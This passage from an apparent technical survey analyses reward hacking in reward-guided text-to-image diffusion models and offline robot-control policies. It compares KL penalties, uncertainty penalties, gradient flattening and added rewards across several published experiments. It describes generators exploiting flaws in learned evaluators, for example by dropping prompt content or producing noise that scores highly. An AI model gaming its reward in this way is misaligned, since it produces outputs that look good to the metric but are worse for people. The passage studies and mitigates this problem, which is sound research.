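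Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion weights. For a prompt about a fox, they rewarded blueness, defined as the average of the blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of the fox's fur, while damped guidance left the fox orange and turned a sweater and the background blue. When they rewarded brightness in a circle at the top right, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene and damped guidance kept him. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out parts of prompts, such as an archaeologist's brush. Damping reduced these faults at least as well as using eight sampled endpoints, with an eighth of the computation per step.

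These tests compare example pictures, and FLUX.1's outputs are not Gaussian, so the user tunes $\sigma$ by hand. The theorem assumes a noise schedule that makes the finished picture independent of the starting noise, but this schedule is unstable near the start, and practical samplers use others. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that those schedules move the mean too little and leave too much variance. These errors partly offset the plug-in error, so a particular sampler's net error could be smaller than the table suggests.

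### Separating the sampler's error from the evaluator's

In the Gaussian example, the reward is the true preference ($r=r^*$), so no output can score higher without being better, and there are no exploits as defined for evaluators. Dandapanthula and Boffi still call the result reward hacking, because the samples move farther from the base model than the reward scale justifies. Similarly, in the FLUX.1 fox example, the formula measures blueness correctly, but the guidance destroys the orange fur that the prompt and the base model supplied.

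This matters most for the ICML case study. *Steered Not Stirred*, with its related generator, scores one possible ending per step, which is the plug-in estimate with $k=1$. If the case study did the same, its distant pairs would be hard for such a sampler. The evaluator's highest scores may lie in a cluster far from the class that the generator is drawing, and the sampler can follow only the local slope. It could push a picture out of the panda cluster without reaching the other one. The sampler might then be the main reason those pictures lie far from both classes. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* also reports that it had to rescale the gradients from one of its steering methods because they were so large, which changes the sampler's target distribution too.

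However, the sampler can't explain the score. HPSv2 gave about the same score to pictures that two classifiers rejected as to pictures of the right class, which is an error in HPSv2 regardless of how the pictures arose. A useful experiment would repeat the 50 pairs with damped guidance. If the damped pictures stayed close to one of the two classes, HPSv2 would still misjudge pictures off the data manifold, but a better sampler would rarely produce them.

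Direct noise optimization backpropagates through the whole sampling process instead of using the plug-in estimate, and it aims for the highest score instead of a tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example, a search run to convergence would put every sample exactly on the peak, leaving no variance. Like plain reward-gradient training, it over-optimizes because nothing in its objective stops it short of the peak. The penalties of Tang and colleagues and of Zhai and colleagues supply a limit, which a damping schedule designed for the plug-in error wouldn't do.

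Staying on the manifold doesn't prevent over-optimization. Dandapanthula and Boffi compared the plug-in sampler with the method in *How to Guide Your Flow*, which filters out the off-manifold part of the reward gradient, and the two behaved similarly.

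## Interventions that separate the two explanations

Researchers can rarely tell from a finished picture whether the generator left the data manifold, but they can change one part of the training and see whether the pictures improve. Keeping the generator near the data should raise held-out scores if the exploits are off-manifold, but fixing on-manifold exploits requires correcting the reward model.

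Neither inference is conclusive. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the base model, including the exaggeration of an ordinary trait, so it reduces both kinds of exploit. A penalized run also makes less progress in the same number of steps, and stopping an unpenalized run early might help just as much.

Comparing two generators at the same evaluator score is fairer. In the earlier two-direction example, the score is ten times as steep off the data as along it. To gain one point, a generator with a free constant moves 0.099 off the data, or ten standard deviations, while a generator at the optimum under a KL penalty moves 0.001. Suppose instead that both directions are ordinary traits that the evaluator rewards equally, but people like one and dislike the other just as much. If the traits vary equally in the data, each generator moves the same distance along both. The two generators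 are then identical at any given score, so the penalty makes no difference.

Even this comparison can mislead. If the disliked trait has a quarter of the variance of the liked one, the KL penalty suppresses the disliked trait more. For each point of score, the penalized generator then gains 0.6 points of true preference and the unpenalized one gains none, although both stay on the manifold. A gain in true preference at equal score therefore shows only that the disliked trait varies less than the liked one.

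Correcting the evaluator with new ratings has a similar weakness. Raters will mark down any speckle they see, so the correction can remove off-manifold errors too.

| Intervention | Prediction if exploits are off-manifold | Prediction if exploits are on-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the generator near the data and keep the evaluator | Held-out scores rise at equal evaluator score | Held-out scores hardly change at equal evaluator score |
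| Smooth the evaluator's gradient and keep its ratings | Held-out scores rise | Little change, unless the errors on ordinary pictures are also steep and narrow |
| Add ratings of ordinary pictures, or reward something the evaluator misses | Little change | Held-out scores rise |

### Anchoring the generator

The usual argument for a KL penalty assumes that exploitation happens off the data manifold. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *PRDP* that the penalty preserves the base model's general ability and keeps pictures close to the distribution where the reward model is accurate. If the reward model is also wrong about ordinary pictures, the second benefit is smaller than they suggest.

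Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, trained the same system with and without the penalty. They first fit a value function, $V(x_t,c)$, a network that looks at a half-denoised picture $x_t$ and predicts the average score of the finished pictures it could become. Its training data are pictures from the base model. The generator then follows the value function's gradient at every denoising step:

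$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,V(x_t,c)-\eta\,\|x_t-x_t^{0}\|^2\,\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the output of the fine-tuned generator's step, $x_t^0$ is the output of the base model's step from the same starting point, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the distance penalty. The printed formula adds the distance where it should subtract it. Both steps sample from Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$, so the gradient of the expected squared distance is $2\sigma^2$ times the gradient of the KL divergence for that step.

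Dai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore or ImageReward and used HPSv2 as the held-out judge. The version with the penalty scored highest on HPSv2, at a modest training score. Versions without it, including two older reward-gradient methods, often scored much lower on HPSv2. At a given training score, the penalized generator's pictures stayed closest to the base model's.

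The gap was widest for the aesthetic predictor. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 45 animal prompts and to the predictor, which scores images without regard to the prompt. Attractive images of the wrong animal are on-manifold exploits, so the penalty probably prevented some on-manifold exploits too. HPSv2 scores are also weak evidence about the PickScore run, since both evaluators started from the same network.

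One example from Dai and colleagues looks more like a departure from the manifold. After 500 steps of direct backpropagation without a penalty, prompts for paintings of animals produced texture-like noise. They call this reward hacking, but noise can also come from unstable training. When Deng and colleagues trained on HPSv2 with a regression method that uses no reward gradient, "A painting of a deer" soon produced meaningless noise. Limiting the size of each update while still training on HPSv2 prevented this. Distinguishing reward hacking from unstable training requires knowing whether the reward model scored the noise highly.

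Dai and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and then used it to score images from new prompts. The average was 0.3575 without the penalty and 0.3589 with it, so the penalty did not lower the score. But because HPSv2 was used for both training and evaluation, we can't tell from these scores whether the pictures improved.

### Penalizing only the doubtful pictures

A uniform penalty also suppresses improvements that the base model rarely produces. *GARDO* penalizes only pictures whose scores look suspicious, about 10% of each batch. It uses reinforcement learning and passes no reward gradient to the generator.

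To find the suspicious pictures, it ranks the batch by the trained evaluator and by two others, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. Let $w(r(x))$ be the share of the batch that picture $x$ beats under evaluator $r$. The uncertainty of the picture is

$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big)+w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big].$$

A picture that scores higher than 95% of the batch on the trained evaluator, but higher than only 30% and 20% on the other two, has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO also replaces the reference for the KL penalty with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps if it doesn't. A separate rule gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

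The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check that a picture contains what the prompt describes. HPSv3 is a newer preference model in the HPS series. The two ungated runs omit a normalization step that, according to GARDO, encourages reward hacking by magnifying tiny differences in score.

| Generator | GenEval (trained) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
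|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The uniform penalty raised HPSv3 above the base model's level but lost much of the gain on GenEval, as less optimization would. The gated runs matched the GenEval score of the run without a penalty and scored higher on PickScore and HPSv3. The same paper also reports better LAION and ImageReward scores and lists both as unseen metrics, but they were used to help decide which pictures to penalize, so PickScore and HPSv3 are more independent tests.

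This is a gain at equal evaluator score, which the off-manifold explanation predicts. The unpenalized generator's noise, blurred backgrounds and ripples also look off-manifold. However, the gate measures disagreement between evaluators, not distance from the data. GARDO interprets disagreement as a sign that the picture lies outside the evaluators' training data, but a gaudy fox that one evaluator scores high and two others score low would also trigger the gate, even if it were on-manifold. An object detector also ignores most aspects of quality, so it can identify every object correctly in a badly degraded picture.

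GARDO keeps resetting its reference, so the penalty limits how fast the generator drifts from the base model but not how far. Held-out scores stayed high anyway. After training on pictures with one to nine objects, the generator drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the base model and 9% for a generator trained with a strong uniform penalty. Distance from the base model therefore can't be what makes an output bad.

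### A penalty on the evaluator as well as the generator

Conservative fine-tuning adds a penalty to the evaluator and keeps the one on the generator. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, call their version BRAID. It assumes a fixed set of rated examples and a base model that has learned what valid designs look like, such as natural images or plausible DNA. The evaluator needs an uncertainty bound $u(x)$ that is large enough to cover its error at every valid design:

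$$|r(x)-r^*(x)|\le u(x).$$

BRAID subtracts this bound from the score before applying the KL penalty, so the optimum becomes

$$p(x)\ \propto\ e^{(r(x)-u(x))/\alpha}\,p_{\text{pre}}(x).$$

One way to obtain the penalized score is to train several evaluators on random resamples of the ratings and use the lowest of their scores.

The KL penalty keeps the generator within the base model's support, but a picture can be ordinary for the base model and still be unlike anything that people rated. The uncertainty penalty discourages such pictures. However, it doesn't use anything the base model learned, so it's a poor safeguard against invalid designs.

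Uehara and colleagues prove a guarantee that follows from the fact that $r-u$ never exceeds $r^*$. Write $J$ for the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\hat J$ for the same quantity with $r-u$ in place of $r^*$. BRAID's generator $p$ maximizes $\hat J$, so for any other generator $\pi$,

$$J(p)\ \ge\ \hat J(p)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(x)].$$

BRAID can therefore fall short of $\pi$ only by twice the average uncertainty at the designs that $\pi$ makes. In terms of the rated data, with distribution $p_{\text{off}}$, this becomes

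$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r^*]\ \le\ \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})+2\sqrt{C_\pi}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{off}}}[u(x)^2]},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio of $\pi$'s probability to $p_{\text{off}}$'s at any rated design. The bound is useful against any competitor that stays where people have given ratings. It says little about competitors that go elsewhere, unless the evaluator's features let it extrapolate reliably, a case that Uehara and colleagues treat separately.

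The guarantee covers both on-manifold and off-manifold errors, but only to the extent that $u$ bounds them. Resampling the ratings shows where there are too few to determine the score. But if every rater likes strong colours, all the resampled evaluators will learn that preference and agree, so $u$ will be small even where the generator exaggerates colour. In the image experiment, each evaluator was a small network on top of CLIP's image vector, so the evaluators presumably also shared any errors in CLIP.

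Uehara and colleagues compared BRAID with ordinary fine-tuning on the unmodified score. They used the same $\alpha$ for both, so any difference comes from the evaluator's penalty and not from the anchor. They tested DNA sequences that switch genes on, RNA sequences that affect protein production, and images. For the sequences, they split the measured data, trained a separate network on one part to act as the true reward, and gave the methods only the weaker designs from the other part. BRAID's designs scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning's.

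For images, the BRAID paper trained reward models on rated photographs and used them to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. As a stand-in for the true reward, it used the LAION predictor's score, set to zero whenever a vision-language model could not find the requested animal in the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the learned score quickly but often produced pictures that failed the animal check, and BRAID did better.

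A KL penalty alone was not enough in these tasks, which suggests that the evaluators were wrong about outputs the penalty still allowed. The test detects images with missing animals, and such images are usually on-manifold. The result is weaker because the image judge is built on CLIP, like the evaluators it checks. Uehara and colleagues also used a limited number of queries to the true reward to choose settings such as the penalty's strength and the length of training, and a developer with only a fixed set of ratings couldn't make those queries.

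### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim leave the evaluator's weights alone and change the point at which they take its gradient. Their hypothesis is that an evaluator generalizes well where its score changes gently and badly where it changes steeply. They measure steepness as the largest drop in score within a small distance $\rho$ of a picture:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|}\Big)\Big].$$

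For small $\rho$, sharpness is close to $\rho$ times the length of the reward gradient. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and found that the sharpness of HPSv2 was negatively correlated with the images' scores from two other evaluators, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67).

These correlations come from a training run, during which many quantities change together. Any quantity that rises steadily as the pictures get worse, including the number of training steps, would correlate with the loss of quality. The measure also does not include direction, so a large reward gradient may point off the data manifold, as the adversarial analogy suggests, or along it.

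The RSA-FT intervention trains the generator on the lowest score near the picture instead of the picture's own score. It combines two perturbations. The pixel perturbation moves the finished picture a distance $\rho$ down the reward gradient before scoring it. The weight perturbation moves the generator's weights a distance $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the score, generates the picture with those weights, and then updates the original weights. In the earlier notation for one training step, the pixel perturbation shifts the picture along $-g$ and the weight perturbation shifts it along $-JJ^\top g$, so the weight perturbation can only test changes that the generator can make.

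The table gives average scores on HPSv2's test prompts. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps, and DRTune computes gradients at a tenth of the steps.

| Training method | Perturbation | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | None | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| | Pixels | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
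| | Weights | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
| | Both | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRTune | None | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| | Pixels | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| | Weights | 34.81 | 21.83 | 0.853 |
| | Both | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

Another of their tables lists 1.452 as the last ImageReward value, but their text agrees with 0.903.

With AlignProp, the perturbations greatly raised every score, including the trained one, so they didn't work by restraining the optimization. Plain AlignProp had barely improved on the base model, and it may just have trained badly. With DRTune, the gains were small, and either perturbation alone slightly lowered PickScore. Plain DRTune had already raised both held-out scores far above the base model's, so those scores gave little sign of hacking. A study with 17 human judges supports the method, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

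Flattening doesn't work by keeping the generator near the base model either. Kim and Sim used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how much the fine-tuned generator's pictures differed from the base generator's. Flattening reduced this distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL, another reward-gradient method, but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

Flattening can't correct every off-manifold error. If an evaluator is linear, $r(x)=w\cdot x$, the lowest score within distance $\rho$ of $x$ is $w\cdot x-\rho\|w\|$. This has the same gradient as the original score, so the generator would move off the data just as before. The leftover slopes that Melamed and colleagues found in two-layer networks are similarly steady over short distances. Flattening helps only where the slope changes within a distance of about $\rho$.

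Kim and Sim set that distance to only $\rho=0.01$. If this is the Euclidean length of the whole change, as in the formula, each colour value of a 512-by-512 picture changes by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hundreds of times less than the smallest step in an 8-bit file. Either the code scales the perturbation differently or HPSv2's slope varies over distances too small to see. The latter would favour the off-manifold explanation, since ordinary pictures differ by much more than that. However, the weight perturbation did at least as well as the pixel one with AlignProp, and it yields only pictures that the generator can produce.

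### Evaluators whose gradients look like pictures

A more direct test would replace the evaluator with one whose gradient stays along the data manifold. Adversarially trained classifiers come close, because their gradients resemble real image content, such as the outline of an animal, instead of noise. Kim and Sim cite earlier findings that guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradient lowers image quality and that adversarially trained classifiers reduce the problem.

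Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the resemblance to robustness off the manifold. They show that if a model's output changes much less when the input moves off the data manifold than when it moves along it, the gradient must lie approximately along the manifold. The gradient has a component $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a component $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. If we add random noise with standard deviation $s$ in every direction to the input, then to first order the noise along the manifold changes the output with variance $s^2\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2$, and the noise perpendicular to it changes the output with variance $s^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Making the output insensitive to noise off the manifold therefore means making $g_{\text{off}}$ small.

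Adversarial training penalizes a classifier's sensitivity in all directions. The labels limit how flat the classifier can become along the data manifold, because it still has to tell a cat from a dog, but they don't limit flattening off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues add that too much robustness also flattens the model along the manifold, which lowers accuracy and makes the gradient less like image content.

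If developers trained an evaluator this way on human ratings and used it for reward-gradient training, its gradient would have little component off the data manifold, so any remaining hacking would have to be mostly on-manifold. The evaluator would still keep every mistake its raters made about ordinary pictures. Kim and Sim consider such an evaluator impractical because robust training needs a more expressive network and more labelled data, so they perturb the inputs of a fixed evaluator instead.

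### Adding rewards for what the evaluator misses

If a reward model is wrong about ordinary images, developers can correct it with more ratings or extra rewards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did both with FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter text-to-image model. They used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't backpropagate the reward.

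Training on a preference model alone led to the usual failure, in which the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. The pictures increasingly left out things the prompt asked for. Ban and colleagues then added two rewards. The faithfulness reward is the share of questions about the requested content that a vision-language model answers with "yes", and the constraint reward discourages unrequested additions when the prompt is strict.

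Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model's pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's pictures, for each preference model used in training. Ban and colleagues trained the Arena preference model on about five million votes from a public comparison site.

| Rewards used in training | With Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
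| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraint | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with two detectors of reward hacking | 63.5% | 57.1% |

With the three rewards in place, more ratings also helped. The win rate was 53.7% when the Arena model was trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with about 100,000, and 64.2% with the full set. Stutz and colleagues' classifier experiments suggested this pattern for on-manifold errors. The improvement is hard to attribute to fixing errors at invisible pixel patterns, because the votes compared ordinary generated pictures and the generator received no reward gradients. The Arena model was also trained with small random colour changes and added pixel noise to make it less sensitive to such low-level features, but preference-only training still degraded.

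The two detectors came from an audit of 205 failures. One checks whether a picture contains garbled or meaningless text. The other compares the picture with the frozen base model's picture for the same prompt to identify which is more photorealistic. It is active only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style, because the trained model tended to turn requested illustrations into photographs.

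The detectors correspond roughly to the two explanations. Garbled text lies off the manifold of real pictures, although human raters have seen plenty of it. A photograph in place of a storybook drawing is an on-manifold exploit, like the cat portrait for a fox prompt. A detector can recognise it more reliably by comparison with the base model.

Ban and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately. Both detectors feed a single veto. If either one fires, the picture loses any positive preference score, and otherwise nothing changes. Let $z$ be the picture's normalized preference score and $v$ be 1 if a detector fires and 0 if not. The preference score that enters training is then

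$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

Adding the veto did not raise the win rate, and the small drops are well within the reported confidence intervals. But clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the detectors and 3% without them, so the text detector may have worked. The comparison provides no similar evidence for the photorealism detector.

The form of the correction mattered more. When Ban and colleagues added the detectors' verdicts to the reward as a bonus instead of using them as a veto, the win rate fell to 52.6% with the Arena model and 41.9% with PickScore. A bonus gives the generator another evaluator to exploit because it rewards passing the check, which a veto does not. All these figures come from a single random seed.

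### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Held fixed | Result | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (Dai and colleagues) | Evaluator and training method | Higher HPSv2 and no collapse into noise | Both fit; the noise points weakly to off-manifold |
| Uniform KL penalty (GARDO's comparison) | Evaluator | Held-out scores recover, trained score drops | Neither |
| KL penalty on doubtful pictures (GARDO) | Evaluator and, in effect, the final trained score | Higher PickScore and HPSv3 | Off-manifold, weakly |
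| Uncertainty penalty (Uehara and colleagues) | KL weight and ratings | Higher stand-in for the true reward | On-manifold, or at least errors that the anchor allows |
| Flattened reward (Kim and Sim) | Evaluator's weights and ratings | All scores rise, much more for a weak baseline | Off-manifold, weakly |
| Extra rewards and more votes (Ban and colleagues) | Base model and training method | Higher win rate | On-manifold, for training without reward gradients |
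| Two detectors with a veto (Ban and colleagues) | The other rewards | No clear change | Not separable |

The strongest evidence for on-manifold errors comes from reinforcement learning, which can't follow the reward gradient off the data manifold. Among the reward-gradient experiments, Dai and colleagues varied the anchor and kept the evaluator fixed, while Uehara and colleagues did the reverse. Testing all four combinations of anchor and evaluator on one generator, with the same ratings and human judges, would show how much of the damage each correction removes.

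## Control, protein design and text, where the true value can be checked

Image researchers can't measure directly how good a picture is, so they compare one learned evaluator with another or ask people to judge. Other fields have more direct tests. Engineers can run a robot and add up the reward it collects, biochemists can make a protein and see whether it folds, and some written answers are either right or wrong. But none of these fields trains generators exactly as image researchers do, which limits how far the results apply to pictures.

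### A policy that follows a critic's gradient

Robot control is the closest match. The generator is a policy $\pi$, a network that takes the robot's current state $s$ (such as the angles and speeds of its joints) and outputs an action $a$ (how hard to drive each motor). The evaluator is a critic, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each later reward discounted by another factor of $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. The policy's weights $\phi$ follow the critic's gradient, backpropagated through the action:

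$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\Big].$$

This is the chain rule from reward-gradient training, with an action in place of the image. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy and the critic learn from a fixed set of recorded steps, without testing the policy's actions. Training an image generator without collecting new ratings is similar.

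However, an action has far fewer dimensions than a picture. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has only three motors, so high codimension can't be what misleads its critic. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $\rho$, its training target is

$$\rho+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The dataset contains the state $s'$, but it may not contain the action $\pi(s')$ that the policy would now take there.

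Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values a critic gives to state-action pairs missing from its training data. They trained DDPG, a standard method, on three fixed Hopper datasets and compared the critic's estimates with the policy's return in the simulator.

| Dataset | How Fujimoto and colleagues collected it |
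|---|---|
| Final buffer | One million steps from a DDPG policy during its own training, with large random changes to its actions for variety |
| Concurrent | One million steps from a DDPG policy in training, while a second policy learned from the same steps at the same time |
| Imitation | One million steps from a fully trained policy |

On all three datasets, the offline policy did much worse than the policy that collected the data, and the critic's estimates were unstable or diverged. With the expert data, the offline policy soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, its estimated value rose rapidly, and it failed to learn.

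The concurrent dataset provides the best comparison because both policies used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one acted in the simulator. That policy's value estimates stayed stable, and it beat the other policy by a wide margin in every trial. When a policy tries an action that its critic overrates, the worse-than-predicted result enters the data and corrects the critic, which can't happen offline.

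A short calculation shows why the estimates can diverge so far. Suppose the critic overrates the policy's unrecorded next action by $\delta$ more than it overrates recorded actions, and let $e$ be its error on recorded actions. The training target passes the error back one step, so

$$e=\gamma\,(e+\delta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the critic ends up overrating recorded actions by $99\,\delta$. An error at actions outside the data therefore makes the critic wrong on the data too. An image evaluator has no such feedback because its developers fit it to ratings that don't depend on its own scores.

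For environments with finitely many states and actions, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. Let $p_M$ be the true probabilities of moving between states, $p_B$ the frequencies in the dataset, and $Q_B$ the value computed from the dataset. The error $\epsilon=Q-Q_B$ satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p_M-p_B\big)\Big(\rho+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_B(s',a')\Big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_M\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').$$

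The first sum is the mismatch between the real environment and the recorded one, and the second carries over the errors of later steps. In a deterministic environment, one recorded example of a step removes the mismatch at that step. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments the value estimate is exact for every reward function if and only if the policy takes only actions that the dataset contains. In a random environment, the estimate can be wrong even for a policy that keeps to recorded actions, because a few recorded outcomes may not reflect the true probabilities.

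Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), applies this to robots. A generative model learns which actions the dataset contains in each state and proposes $n$ of them. A small network then adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one the critic rates highest. BCQ only imitates the data when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and becomes ordinary Q-learning, which searches all actions, when both are very large. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were stable. It also used two critics and gave more weight to the lower estimate, so the constraint on actions may not fully explain these results.

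Hopper's motors accept any force within their range, so no action in that range is the equivalent of static in an image. The policy left the critic's training data, which makes these failures look like off-manifold exploits, but it is closer to a generator that makes a trail-camera photograph when nobody has rated any. Control experiments show that an evaluator can go badly wrong outside its training data even when the data manifold doesn't have high codimension.

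### Confining the policy to the data

A cleaner experiment changes only how far the policy may move from the data. In *PLAS*, Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) first train a variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. Its decoder turns a short code and the robot's state into an action like those in the data. The policy outputs a code with each entry between −2 and 2, and the critic's gradient reaches the policy through the fixed decoder. An optional extra layer, also trained on the critic's gradient, can then move each entry of the decoded action by up to $\epsilon$, where actions range from −1 to 1.

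The table shows the true performance for different values of $\epsilon$, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. An untrained policy collected the "random" datasets, and a partly trained policy collected the "medium" datasets.

| Largest move, $\epsilon$ | Hopper, medium | Walker2d, medium | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, random |
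|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 25.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 64.8 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 42.2 | 11.6 | 27.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 62.1 | 42.2 | 12.2 | 27.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 13.3 | 28.3 | −0.3 |

On the medium Hopper data, a policy that can move up to 0.2 from the decoder's actions is hardly better than a random one. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops to critic errors at actions outside the data. But on Walker2d a move of 0.1 raised the score by half, and on HalfCheetah the limit made almost no difference. The effect of leaving the data therefore depends on the robot. Larger moves may do less harm on random data because an untrained policy acts erratically, so a changed action is often still close to a recorded one. Zhou and colleagues averaged over only three training runs and consider the random Walker2d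 results too unstable to compare.

Complete confinement can also reduce performance. On the medium Walker2d data, the confined policy scored 44.6, while BRAC, an older method that penalizes distance from the data, scored 81.1.

### Steering a fixed policy through its noise

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise $w$ and denoises it into an action. Its method, DSRL, leaves the diffusion policy fixed and trains a small network to choose $w$, whereas direct noise optimization searches separately for each picture. The offline version has one critic for actions and another for noise, and the noise critic is trained to predict the action critic's value for the action the noise produces.

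Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that DSRL needs no penalty for leaving the data, because the diffusion policy turns any noise into an action like those in its training data, so the method never evaluates the action critic on unfamiliar actions. DSRL was the best method on about half of ten offline benchmark tasks. It raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on one object-manipulation task and from 0% to 53% on another, but the rate stayed at 0% on two tasks. In a maze where DSRL reached 40%, a method that penalizes distance from the data reached 91%.

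DSRL also raised a real robot arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 of 10 attempts to 9 of 10, after about 40 practice episodes. However, the robot collected real rewards during that practice, which could correct the critic when it overrated an action. The result therefore doesn't show how well noise steering controls the errors of a fixed evaluator.

Two later papers dispute the claim that any noise is safe. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, trained DSRL on the simulated robot HalfCheetah with a limit of 100 on the length of the noise vector. Ordinary random noise would need about 10,000 entries to be that long, and HalfCheetah has six motors, so the limit was very loose. During training, the noise vectors grew longer and the success rate fell. Simsir and Oguz instead add a learned shift $\Delta$ to ordinary noise and limit its average squared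 length:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\,w+\Delta_\theta(s,w))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_\theta(s,w)\|^2\le\delta .$$

For small, smooth shifts in the noise, half the squared length of the shift approximates the KL divergence from ordinary noise, so the usual limit of $\delta=0.35$ on the squared length allows about 0.18 nats. A multiplier on the penalty rises when the shifts exceed the limit and falls when they don't. The method earned up to 25% more reward than earlier ones and kept the policy's actions more varied. Over three training runs, the noise grew as success fell, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

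Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, come closest to reward-gradient training. Their generator turns a latent vector into an action in one step, so they can backpropagate the action critic's gradient all the way to the network that chooses the vector:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[Q\big(s,\ \pi_\beta(s,\pi_\phi(s))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ chooses the latent vector and $\pi_\beta$ turns it into an action. The generator's weights $\beta$ are trained only to imitate the data, so the critic never changes them. Im and colleagues keep the latent vector typical by restricting it to a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, the usual length of a Gaussian noise vector with $d$ entries.

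Without the sphere, the latent vectors grew steadily longer and the success rate dropped. Restricting each entry to between −2 and 2 instead also reduced success, because the vectors ended up near the limit, where the gradient almost vanishes. So part of the sphere's advantage may come from better-behaved gradients rather than from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

Im and colleagues also compared ways of keeping the policy close to the data, training the critic by the same method each time. Training the policy directly on actions, with a penalty of weight $\alpha$ for leaving the data, did well only near one value of $\alpha$, which differed between tasks. Their own method worked about equally well when they varied a corresponding weight from 0.01 to 300. On a real robot with 50 demonstrations per task, their method had the highest success rate on all four tasks, with 20 trials each.

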